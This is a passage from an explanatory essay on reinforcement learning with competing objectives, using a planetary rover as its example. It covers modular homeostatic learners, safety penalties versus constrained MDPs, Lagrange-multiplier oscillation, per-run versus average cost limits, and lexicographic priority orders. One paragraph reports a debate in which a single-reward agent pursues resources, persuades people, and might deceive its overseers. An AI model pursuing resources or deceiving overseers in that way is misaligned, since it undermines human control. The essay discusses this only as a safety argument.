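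This persistence can keep an agent from switching back and forth. Without the reset, though, a rover built this way might stay parked in the sun with a full battery while its coolant alarm rises. The experiments used only two needs at a time and included no agent with a merged drive, so they show that competition can work, but not that it works better than summing the needs.

Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, tested a similar competition between needs on a physical robot whose charging station stood in a hot area. The robot's program simulates a flock moving between two attraction points, one for battery charge and one for temperature. Internal sensors set the strength of each attraction, and the share of the flock at each point determines which colour of lamp the robot seeks or avoids. The robot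 learned to associate one colour with charging and the other with heat, and it recharged without overheating.

### One learner for each need

The most direct way to test separation is to give each need its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared an agent built this way with a single learner trained on Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive. Both agents moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated at each corner. Each of an agent's four internal levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps and had to learn as it went.

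The single learner's reward was the fall in the combined drive, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. In the modular agent, each of four smaller networks received a reward for only one need, although all four saw the whole situation. The two agents had about the same number of adjustable parameters in total. For every possible move $a$, each network estimates $Q_i(a)$, the discounted relief of need $i$ that should follow. The agent adds these estimates, which act as votes, and makes the move

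$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(a).$$

Dulberg and colleagues added up how far the four levels were from their set points and averaged the total over the second half of the run. They varied how long each agent spent moving partly at random, from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner improved as this phase got longer. The modular agent's performance hardly depended on it, and with only one step it did at least as well as the best single learners. Their explanation is that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When the agent heads for water because it is thirsty, the hunger network gets data from a part of the grid it wouldn't have led the agent to.

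Given enough time, the single learner largely caught up with the modular agent. In runs where randomness declined over 5,000 steps, it overshot the set points at first and settled later than the modular agent. Other tests had already shown that by the end of training it could bring the levels close to a range of set points.

Halfway through those runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three needs in balance, but the single learner lost its balance and didn't clearly recover. The fixed level resembles a jammed gauge on the rover, so this result looks like a strong practical argument for keeping needs apart.

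I suspect that the drive formula explains much of it. With only one need, the formula with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ reduces to the squared deviation, so the modular agent's rewards add up to a sum of squares, in which no need suppresses another. The single learner's combined drive does suppress. The fixed level is 15 away from its set point, so correcting another need from a deviation of 1 to 0 earns the single learner

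$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002,$$

while the network responsible for that need in the modular agent earns 1. The jammed reading thus cut the single learner's reward for looking after its other needs about 450-fold. A fairer comparison would train the single learner on the sum of squares as well, but the 2022 experiments didn't include one. The formula doesn't explain the exploration result as easily.

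The group's longer paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested the idea in more varied environments. Modular agents again explored without a separate exploration mechanism and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their needs better balanced as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two advantages to this exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

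### When the learners disagree

Adding votes is still merging, only later. If all the learners estimate what will follow under the same policy $\pi$, their votes add up to the value of the summed reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

A modular agent of this kind trades its needs off against each other at the same rates as a single learner trained on that sum. If the designer multiplies the battery learner's rewards by ten, its vote becomes ten times as large. Dulberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all four needs the same set point, starting level and rate of decline.

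Separate learners can also make a mistake that a single learner doesn't. Each of the four networks uses ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of a move as if that network alone will choose every later move. Suppose the rover is at a fork and can make only one trip, either east to the sun or west to the depot. Each trip is worth 1 to one learner and 0 to the other, and a delay of one step multiplies the value by 0.9. The battery learner values going east at 1 and waiting at 0.9, because it assumes the rover will go east next. The supplies learner likewise values going west at 1 and waiting at 0.9. The total is 1 for either trip and 1.8 for waiting, so the rover waits at every step. A single learner would value either trip at 1 and waiting at 0.9, so the rover would leave.

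The trap disappears if each learner estimates the relief that follows from what the rover actually does. Waiting forever brings no relief, so its value falls to 0. But the learners are then no longer independent, since each has to revise its estimates whenever another changes the rover's behaviour. The trap also depends on how heavily the learners discount future relief. With the discount factor of 0.5 that Dulberg and colleagues used, waiting would only tie with leaving in this example. They chose 0.5 because it worked best for the single learner. At that setting, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of an immediate one, so their task did little to test learners that have to agree on a long plan. They name coordination as an open problem and suggest adding another learner to adjust the weight of each vote.

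If only the most urgent need determines the action, the agent avoids the deadlock but misses opportunities. In the next example, the battery is the most urgent need. The numbers are invented and represent each learner's estimate of how much an action would help or harm.

| Action | Battery | Supplies | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright slope, away from the depot | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dimmer slope on the way to the depot | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
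| Shortcut to sun and depot along the edge of a drop | 9 | 9 | −4 | 14 |

If the battery learner alone chooses the action, the rover goes to the bright slope and gets no closer to its coolant. If the rover adds the learners' votes, it takes the shortcut, because the gains in charge and coolant outweigh the danger of the drop. The designer could make the rover choose the dimmer slope, which is safe and serves both needs, by excluding any action that the safety learner rates below some limit and adding the votes only for the rest.

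## Should safety be a penalty in the sum or a separate constraint?

A rover that rules out every action its safety learner rates below some limit is treating safety as a constraint. A rover that adds the safety vote to the others is treating danger as a penalty. Designers face the same choice when they write the reward. With the penalty method, the agent learns from

$$r_t - \lambda c_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is a cost (1 for each collision, say) and the weight $\lambda$ is how much task reward one unit of cost cancels. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the designer sets a limit $d$ and the agent looks for

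$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

When there are several costs, each can have its own limit.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. A fast policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and a careful one earns 70 at a cost of 5. The constraint rules out the fast policy. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ does so only if $90 - 12\lambda$ is less than $70 - 5\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ to be above about 2.9. To work that out before training either policy, the designer would need to know what both earn.

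In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to penalties mainly because nobody can convert a safety requirement into the right penalty weight before training. If the weight is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement is of no use. A constraint can set its limit at that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the agent for improving past it.

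Critics answer that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a wrong one makes the agent unsafe just as a wrong reward does. Ray and colleagues conjecture that rules about what not to do carry over better between tasks, since "do not hit people" applies whatever the robot is building, but they don't claim that constraints solve the problem of wrong cost functions.

### How a multiplier finds the weight

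OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the usual training method with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Instead of fixing the fine, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets it. The fine is called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

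$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size. In the textbook's example with $\alpha = 0.25$, suppose the agent switches immediately to whichever policy currently scores higher.

| Round | $\lambda$ | Fast: $90 - 12\lambda$ | Careful: $70 - 5\lambda$ | Agent's choice | Cost minus limit |
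|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 70 | fast | +4 |
| 2 | 1 | 78 | 65 | fast | +4 |
| 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 | fast | +4 |
| 4 | 3 | 54 | 55 | careful | −3 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 63 | 58.75 | fast | +4 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 51 | 53.75 | careful | −3 |

The multiplier never settles. From round 5 on, it repeats a seven-round cycle in which the agent drives fast three times and carefully four times. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 8, but the agent is 50% over the limit in three of the seven rounds.

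Real learners change more gradually, and they oscillate for a further reason. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier adds up all past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit. It is therefore at its highest when the cost falls back to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below. By the time the cost climbs back to the limit, the multiplier is at its lowest. They add two terms, also used in many industrial controllers, that respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. This damped the swings in their tests.

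Others have had mixed results with this fix. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the fix and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes lag and sensitivity to settings as problems. Its method estimates disturbances during training and gradually lowers the target from the agent's initial cost to the limit. In the best case, it cut the rate of violations by 74%.

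These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning in the field actually collides with things. A hard override does not rely on the multiplier. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an override, which intervenes when it predicts a violation one step ahead, with an adaptive penalty based on the same prediction. On a simulated quadrotor, the violation rate reached 35% with the penalty, while the override allowed no violations by construction. The rover could use an override for a drop it can see, but one step of warning would not help prevent slow wear.

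### A policy that no weights select

Suppose the rover can learn three policies, each with a task score and a safety score that don't change between runs. Higher scores are better. The last column gives the weighted total, with weight $w$ on the task score and $1-w$ on the safety score.

| Policy | Task | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
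| Timid | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, meaning that no alternative improves on any of them in one respect without doing worse in another. But no weights select the balanced policy, because the totals for bold and timid add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem in *Scalar reward is not enough*, which explains that where the Pareto front curves inwards, no linear weighting favours the policies there. On a graph of task against safety, the straight line from bold to timid passes through (5, 5), and the balanced policy lies below that line.

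If the designer instead requires a safety score of at least 4 in every run, the bold policy is ruled out, and the balanced policy is better than the timid one, with a task score of 4 compared with 0.

With a Lagrange multiplier, the agent is still maximising a weighted sum at any moment, so it doesn't find the balanced policy either. When the multiplier on safety is 1, the bold and timid policies tie at 10 and the balanced policy gets 8. Below 1 the agent prefers the bold policy, and above 1 it prefers the timid one. Training would swing between these two and skip the balanced policy the designer wanted.

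### Limits on the average and limits on each run

The limit in a standard CMDP applies to the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the limit. If the rover only needs an average safety score of 4, it can pick a policy at random before each run, choosing the bold one 60% of the time and the timid one 40%. This mixture has an average safety score of 4 and earns 6 on the task, compared with 4 for the balanced policy, but it leaves 60% of runs with no safety at all. The mixture is the best possible solution to the problem as the designer stated it, so the algorithm hasn't failed.

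Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often this happens in a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 25. They compared agents that limit the average cost with agents that limit the average *excess*, which is $\max(0, C - 25)$ for a run with total cost $C$. A run within the limit has an excess of 0, so it can't offset a run that exceeds the limit. They trained one pair of agents for this limit alone and another pair to handle a range of limits.

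| Trained for | Limit applies to | Return | Mean cost | Runs over 25 | Mean cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit | average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% | 54 |
| One limit | excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33 |
| A range | average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46 |
| A range | excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31 |

Both agents with a limit on the average cost met it but still went over 25 in about a third of their runs, often by a factor of two. Limiting the excess reduced the return by 18% in the first pair but by only 2% in the second, so the return lost to more reliable safety depends heavily on how the agent is trained. The agents also need to track how much of the allowance they have used, because a risk that is acceptable when most of the allowance remains is unacceptable when it is nearly gone.

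The same idea lets the rover choose the balanced policy. Suppose the rover loses $\mu$ points for every point by which a run's safety score falls short of 4. The bold policy then gets $10 - 4\mu$, the balanced one 4 and the timid one 0. If $\mu$ is above 1.5, the balanced policy scores highest, and no mixture beats it. The rover still maximises one number, but that number is no longer a plain weighted sum.

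*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent can break a safety rule at particular steps while its total for the run stays below the limit. If the rover spends one second of an hour's drive at the edge of a drop, its total barely changes, but it could fall in that second. The safety alarm therefore needs a limit at every step. Coolant use and wheel wear add up over time, so a limit on the total suits them.

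### Several costs under one limit

Suppose the rover's designer will accept eight deep discharges, which wear out the battery, and two light collisions per mission. If each event counts as one point toward a shared limit of ten, ten deep discharges use up the allowance meant for collisions, and a single unavoidable collision then breaks the limit. More dangerously, a rover that avoids deep discharges by recharging early can have ten collisions, five times as many as the designer intended, and still be within the limit.

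A single limit also means a single multiplier, so each point of cost carries the same penalty whether it comes from a collision or a deep discharge, and the agent accepts more of whichever brings in more task reward per point. This is efficient if the costs are interchangeable, as they are when each is a probability of losing the rover. Otherwise, pooling the costs fixes how much battery wear counts as equal to a collision, just as a weighted sum of alarms does.

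Much research on safe learning nevertheless uses pooled costs. Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues built, records a cost for each kind of hazard as well as a combined one. In their experiments, however, any unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 "regardless of source", and one limit applies to all of them. Safety Gymnasium, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires used, returns one combined cost per step. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which robot hands play the piano, takes a weighted sum of costs for excessive motion, contact between the hands, power use and risk to particular joints, and sets one limit for the sum.

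Some papers do distinguish between safety constraints. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, plots violations of each constraint separately for eight algorithms. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a version of its method with a separate budget for each cost, such as one for collisions and one for battery level. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks safety costs by priority instead of pooling them.

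Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared the two approaches on three driving tasks. One version of their agent had a limit of 25 on the pooled cost, and the other had a limit of 15 on each of the two or three kinds of cost in a task.

| Task | Pooled limit: return | Pooled limit: total cost | Separate limits: return | Separate limits: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 12.5 | 17.2 | 14.15 | 12.45 |
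| Press buttons | 4.7 | 16 | 5.64 | 16.86 |
| Push a box | 5.3 | 12.4 | 5.16 | 9.42 |

Separate limits gave a higher return and a lower cost in the first task. In the second, they gave a higher return but a slightly higher cost, and in the third, about the same return at a lower cost. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because each rests on five training runs and the agent with separate limits also learned a separate prediction for each cost, which may have helped by itself.

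Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results show more clearly that an agent can respect separate limits, which give a designer control over each cost that a pooled limit can't. In the goal task, the costs come from entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. When they raised only the hazard limit from 0 to 25, the hazard cost rose from 2.66 to 5.89, and neither vase cost increased. When they raised only the limit on moving vases, that cost rose from 1.67 to 5.16 and the hazard cost stayed about the same.

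Costs can each stay within separate limits while their total is too high, the same problem that led hospitals to add up vital signs. With each limit at 25, the three costs were 13.72, 2.19 and 14.25, all well within their limits, but the benchmark's total was 27.85, above the usual limit of 25. A designer who cares about the total can add it as another constraint.

### Choosing the limit

With constraints, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight but must still choose a limit, and a bad limit can make the agent useless. With all three limits at 0 in the goal task, the agent had a return of −0.33 and still had a total cost of 4.30. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a limit of 20 on every task in a set. Returns on the pushing and button tasks fell to near zero for every method, including one that learned from the true costs. A strict priority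 order needs no limit because the designer doesn't have to know in advance how much safety is attainable, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) points out.

Setting a limit also doesn't ensure that the agent will meet it. In the 2019 experiments of Ray and colleagues, averaged over 18 tasks, the two multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit but earned only 24% and 33% as much reward as an unconstrained agent. A third method, which computes the penalty from scratch at each update, earned 78% as much reward but exceeded the limit by 59% as much as the unconstrained agent did. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that every existing method it tested broke the limit on at least one task, while its own method met the limit on all of them.

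### Is one reward enough?

The choice between penalties and constraints is part of a wider dispute. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single-number reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. They treat methods with several objectives, or with special attention to risk, as solutions to particular cases that maximising a single reward would also cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that methods with several objectives are more general, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

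Both sides can cite evolution. Animals have separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain, but these evolved through selection for reproduction alone, so an agent with one reward might develop separate internal signals too. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable. But the agent would have to change its own internal structure, and they think it is more practical for designers to build the signals in.

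Vamplew and colleagues call reliance on a single reward an unacceptable safety risk. To show how a simple goal can produce rich abilities, Silver and his co-authors had imagined an agent that is rewarded for every round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They want separate measures for safety and ethics, partly so that people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and change that trade-off. They admit that this wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

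The three rover policies show that part of the disagreement is about weighted sums rather than single numbers. No choice of weights makes the balanced policy score highest, which supports Vamplew and colleagues. But a penalty for falling short of a safety score of 4 does, and each run still gets a single number. Silver and his co-authors had explicitly said that a single reward can represent "risk-averse utilities".

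However, no single number per run can reproduce a limit on the average. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out the classical theorem that an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of one number exactly when they meet four conditions. One of these, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Under the average limit, the designer rejects the bold policy and accepts the balanced one. Now mix each of them with the timid policy, 60 to 40. The bold mixture scores 6 on the task and 4 on safety, and the balanced mixture scores 2.4 on the task and 6.4 on safety. Both meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the bold mixture for its higher task score, which violates independence.

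A defender of single rewards can fairly argue that nobody should want a limit on the average, because it makes an unsafe run acceptable if other runs are safe. But that argument doesn't help a designer who can't say how large the penalty for a shortfall should be.

The practical case for keeping costs separate is therefore stronger than the theoretical one. A designer can read a limit on collisions, argue about it with colleagues and change it later. Moghimi and Ávila Pires built agents that handle a range of limits by taking them as an input to the policy, so an operator could tighten the rover's collision limit before a difficult descent without retraining the policy. If training had fixed the trade-off in a single reward, the operator would have no limit to adjust.

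## Can a strict priority order be written as one number?

A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, needs no weights or limits. It ranks states the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter, with later letters used only to break ties. Suppose the rover's designer puts safety first, followed by damage, battery and supplies. One state is then more urgent than another if its reading is higher on the first alarm where the two differ. A rover 3.5 metres from a drop and otherwise in perfect condition (safety 0.3, the rest 0) counts as more urgent than one 4 metres away (safety 0.2) with its other three alarms at 0.9.

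A strict priority order compares each alarm only with itself, so the designer can change the unit or the zero of any alarm without affecting the ranking. Ebert and Welsch found no rule with this property, but they considered only continuous rankings, and a strict priority order is not continuous. If two rovers tie on safety and damage, the battery alarm decides between them. If one of them then moves slightly closer to the drop, the safety alarm decides and the battery alarm no longer affects the ranking.

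### Too few rational numbers

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can reproduce such an order when the signals vary continuously. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof, which needs only two alarms. Let $u(s,b)$ be the supposed urgency score for a safety reading $s$ and a battery reading $b$. For any two safety readings $s < s'$, the strict order requires

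$$u(s,0) < u(s,1) < u(s',0) < u(s',1).$$

Each safety reading therefore has its own interval on the number line, from $u(s,0)$ to $u(s,1)$, and no two of these intervals overlap. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so we can match each safety reading to a different rational. But all the rationals fit in one endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore more safety readings than rationals, so the score can't exist.

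The proof applies to any formula, however complicated or discontinuous. One number can store two readings, but storing both doesn't guarantee that the score preserves their priority order. For example, interleaving the digits of a safety alarm of 0.25 and a second reading of 0.71 gives 0.2751, from which anyone can recover both. But readings of 0.21 and 0.90 give 0.2910, which is a higher score even though the safety alarm is lower.

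### Ten levels per alarm

If each alarm has only ten levels, from 0 to 9, a single score works. Leaving out supplies, the designer can use

$$100 \times \text{safety} + 10 \times \text{damage} + \text{battery}.$$

A rover at safety level 2, damage level 1 and battery level 7 scores 217. Damage and battery together can add at most 99, so they can never outweigh one level of safety. The score is an ordinary weighted sum in which one safety level counts as much as 100 battery levels. This weighting preserves the priority order because the battery level can change by at most nine.

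More generally, a score exists whenever all the states can be listed, even if the list never ends. Dean's proof assigns scores in the order of the list. Each new state gets a number between those of its nearest neighbours in the priority order among the states already scored. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers.

Real sensors report a finite number of levels, so a programmer can encode the order as one number despite Debreu's result. Four alarms with 65,536 levels each, as from 16-bit sensors, fit exactly into a 64-bit whole number. But the usual 64-bit format for decimals keeps only 53 significant binary digits, so at the highest scores it would round the supplies reading to 32 levels.

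### Why the digits fail under risk

Suppose the rover can stay in the shade, where its battery alarm will reach 9, or drive along a ledge into the sun, where the alarm will fall to 0. The drive has a 0.001 chance of raising its safety alarm by one level, and the two plans are otherwise the same. Staying has an expected score of 9 and driving has an expected score of $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$, so a rover that minimises the expected score drives. Under a strict order, the rover compares the expected safety alarms first. These are 0.001 for driving and 0 for staying, so it stays in the shade.

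With these weights, the rover would accept up to a 9% chance of losing a safety level to avoid the battery alarm. Raising the safety weight to a million lowers the limit to 9 in a million, but no finite weight lowers it to 0. A large weight can enforce the strict order only if the designer knows which risks the rover will face. For example, if any two plans with different risks of losing a safety level differed by at least one in a million, any weight above 9 million would be enough. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known, fixed environment.

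Adding rewards over time causes the same failure even when nothing is random. Twelve steps at battery level 9 add up to 108, more than one step at safety level 1, so the rover would accept the safety step to avoid the battery steps. The digit score therefore works as a trigger, which only compares current readings, but does not always work as a reward.

### The condition that a strict order breaks

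John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classical theorem behind single-number rewards, which has four axioms. Three of them are completeness, transitivity and independence. Completeness means that any two options can be ranked, and transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two others doesn't reverse the preference between them. A limit on the average cost violates independence because it allows such reversals.

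The fourth condition is continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there must be a break-even chance of C at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields either A or C. For the rover, let A be a state with no alarms, B a state with the battery alarm at 9, and C a state with the safety alarm at 9. The digit scores of these states are 0, 9 and 900, so the break-even chance of C is 1%. A strict order has no break-even point, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and removing that chance leaves A, which is better than B.

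A strict order meets the other three conditions. Independence holds because mixing a third gamble into both of the original two shrinks every difference between them by the same factor. The first alarm on which they differ therefore doesn't change, and the same gamble still has the higher reading on it.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that dropping the continuity axiom from expected utility theory adds only strict priority orders. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent, they can be represented by giving each option a list of expected utilities. The agent compares two options' lists entry by entry and decides by the first entry that differs. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has one entry.

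*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a proof that builds the list of scores for $n$ possible outcomes. A gamble is a point in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. Independence guarantees a linear score that never contradicts the agent's preferences, although it may leave ties. The tied gambles differ in fewer directions, so the same argument gives another linear score for ranking them. Repeating this step produces the whole list, which has at most $n-1$ scores.

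The designer can also add any multiple of the safety entry to the damage entry without changing any choice, because damage counts only when safety is tied. But adding even a tiny multiple of the damage entry to the safety entry would bring back an exchange rate between the two.

### From single gambles to a whole mission

Hausner's theorem concerns gambles over final outcomes, whereas a rover goes through a sequence of events. Shakerinava and colleagues connect the two with a condition they call memorylessness: past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, unless an event ends the run. The utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ is then

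$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $r(e)$ is a list of rewards, one per priority, and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ takes the place of the usual discount factor. Higher priorities can affect the entries below them, but not the other way round.

Their general theorem states that the list has finite length, but this requires an extra assumption. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) points out that Hausner's axioms can require an infinitely long list when there are infinitely many outcomes. An agent that gives each event strict priority over all later ones meets every condition in the theorem but needs another list entry for every step.

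The problem doesn't arise in the case that matters most for safety, where one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Shakerinava and colleagues call this axiom "Safety First", and they keep continuity for choices among safe outcomes. Together with independence, the axiom implies that the agent always prefers the plan with the lower risk of the worst outcome. If one plan has a 1% chance of that outcome and another has 2%, the agent can disregard the 1% they share, which leaves only the second plan with any risk.

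The result is a list with two entries: a safe run is worth $(0, R)$, where $R$ is its task reward, and a run that ends in the worst outcome is worth $(-1, 0)$. Averaged over runs, the first entry is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected task reward, with disastrous runs counting as 0. If the rover drills a rock worth 10 and then has a 10% chance of a fatal fall on the way home, the plan is worth $(-0.1, 9)$. Any plan with a 9% risk beats it, even one that earns no task reward. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier rule of this kind from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth.

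Under these axioms, it doesn't matter when a disaster happens. A rover that falls after sending home data on a hundred rocks ranks no higher than one that falls in its first hour. The discount multiplier on the safety entry must therefore be exactly 1, because a smaller one would make later falls count for less. A designer who values the data already sent would have to reject part of this scheme.

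### What survives without continuity

In an ordinary decision problem with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, some policy is best from every starting state and never chooses at random. Neither property is guaranteed in a constrained problem, where the best policy may be a mixture, like the 60–40 mix of bold and timid rovers, or may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that both properties hold under a strict order. They attribute the difference to independence, which a strict order satisfies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that constrained problems violate both independence and continuity.

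The proof handles one priority at a time. In each state, the rover keeps only the actions that are best for safety. All policies that use only these actions are equally good for safety, so choosing among them for the next priority is an ordinary problem with one reward.

However, the theorem requires every multiplier to be below 1, which excludes the safety entry of the paper's own two-part reward. The theorem's conclusion still holds for that reward. If the rover always takes one of the safest actions, the lowest achievable risk equals the chance that it has already fallen plus the expected risk still to come. The expected risk can't be negative, so the chance that the rover has fallen never exceeds the lowest achievable risk, however long the mission lasts. The task reward can then have an ordinary discount factor below 1.

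### Should anyone give up continuity?

Continuity implies that no outcome is too terrible to risk for a small gain, provided the risk is small enough. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes a widespread intuition that this is wrong. Someone with a very high lifetime income might refuse to take any risk of losing all of it, however small, to gain one more dollar a year. Blume and colleagues report a suspicion that theorists adopted the continuity axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

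Defenders of continuity reply that people take such risks all the time. Stefánsson's example is crossing a road again to pick up a dropped £5 note, at a small risk of being killed by a car. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that people's willingness to take such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be unreasonable.

Another objection, which they find more challenging, is that someone who keeps refusing tiny risks may give up a great deal to avoid a combined risk that is still tiny. They answer that a refusal can be reasonable as a single decision even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. That answer is little help to the rover's designer, who is writing a general policy. A rover that turned down 10,000 drives, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it, would bring back no samples in order to avoid a total risk of about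 1 in 100,000.

It is also hard to give up continuity only for disasters. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagined a series of incomes that falls from over a million dollars a year to nothing, one dollar at a time. Accepting fair gambles between neighbouring incomes seems harmless. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace the consequences with five outcomes from $a$ (best) to $e$ (worst). Suppose $b$ is as good as an even gamble between $a$ and $c$, $c$ is as good as one between $b$ and $d$, and $d$ is as good as one between $c$ and $e$. If we replace $c$ in the first gamble with its equivalent gamble, and then do the same for $d$, we find that $b$ is as good as a gamble with a one-in-eight chance of $e$ and no result better than $a$. Adding more steps makes the chance of disaster smaller, but never 0.

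Replacing an outcome with an equally good gamble relies on part of the independence axiom, which some philosophers reject. Stefánsson reaches essentially the same conclusion without it, by assuming that an agent will always accept a slightly worse bad outcome if it becomes sufficiently less likely. He blocks the conclusion by setting a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic and not extending these small trades past it. He also considers letting agents risk a catastrophe for a large improvement but not a small one. Refusing even the large improvement seems too extreme to him.

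The edge of the drop is a natural threshold for the rover, because going over it matters much more than being a centimetre closer to it. That is a reason to give strict priority to preventing a fall rather than to reducing the safety alarm. A rover that ranked the alarm first would let its battery run flat to gain a centimetre of clearance when it was already 4 metres from the edge.

Even strict priority for avoiding a fall is hard to defend when only the machine is at stake. If parking is the safest option, a rover that follows this rule never leaves its landing site. A team that sends it out to drill has accepted some chance of losing it in exchange for samples, so the team has a break-even point. The case for strict priority is stronger when a collision could injure a driver, because the designer may reasonably refuse to weigh an injury against rock samples. Shakerinava and colleagues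 recommend lexicographic objectives only where goals can't be traded off, and concede that such cases may be less common in practice.

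## How do agents learn a strict priority order, and what does it cost them?

A designer may have good reason to put a driver's safety strictly above rock samples, but the rover has to learn that order from estimates. Two actions hardly ever have exactly equal estimated risks, so a second priority used only to break exact ties would almost never affect the rover's choice. Most learning methods therefore treat nearly equal estimates as ties.

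### Thresholds and slack

An early method puts a cap on the higher priority. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), explain it with a donkey that stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it guards both and starves. It should lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to live. If $R_{\text{crit}}$ is the amount it needs and $R$ the amount a policy provides, the policy's first score is

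$$\min(R_{\text{crit}}, R).$$

All policies that keep the donkey alive now tie, so the agent chooses between them by the number of stolen plates. Gabor and colleagues point out that a lower criterion is useless unless several policies tie on the main one, and the cap creates these ties. For the rover, capping the chance of avoiding a collision at 99% would make all plans with a collision risk of 1% or less count as equally safe.

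Slack is how far an objective may fall short of its best achievable value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes (a fixed threshold) with one who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible (slack). Slack is easier to set than a threshold when nobody knows what is achievable.

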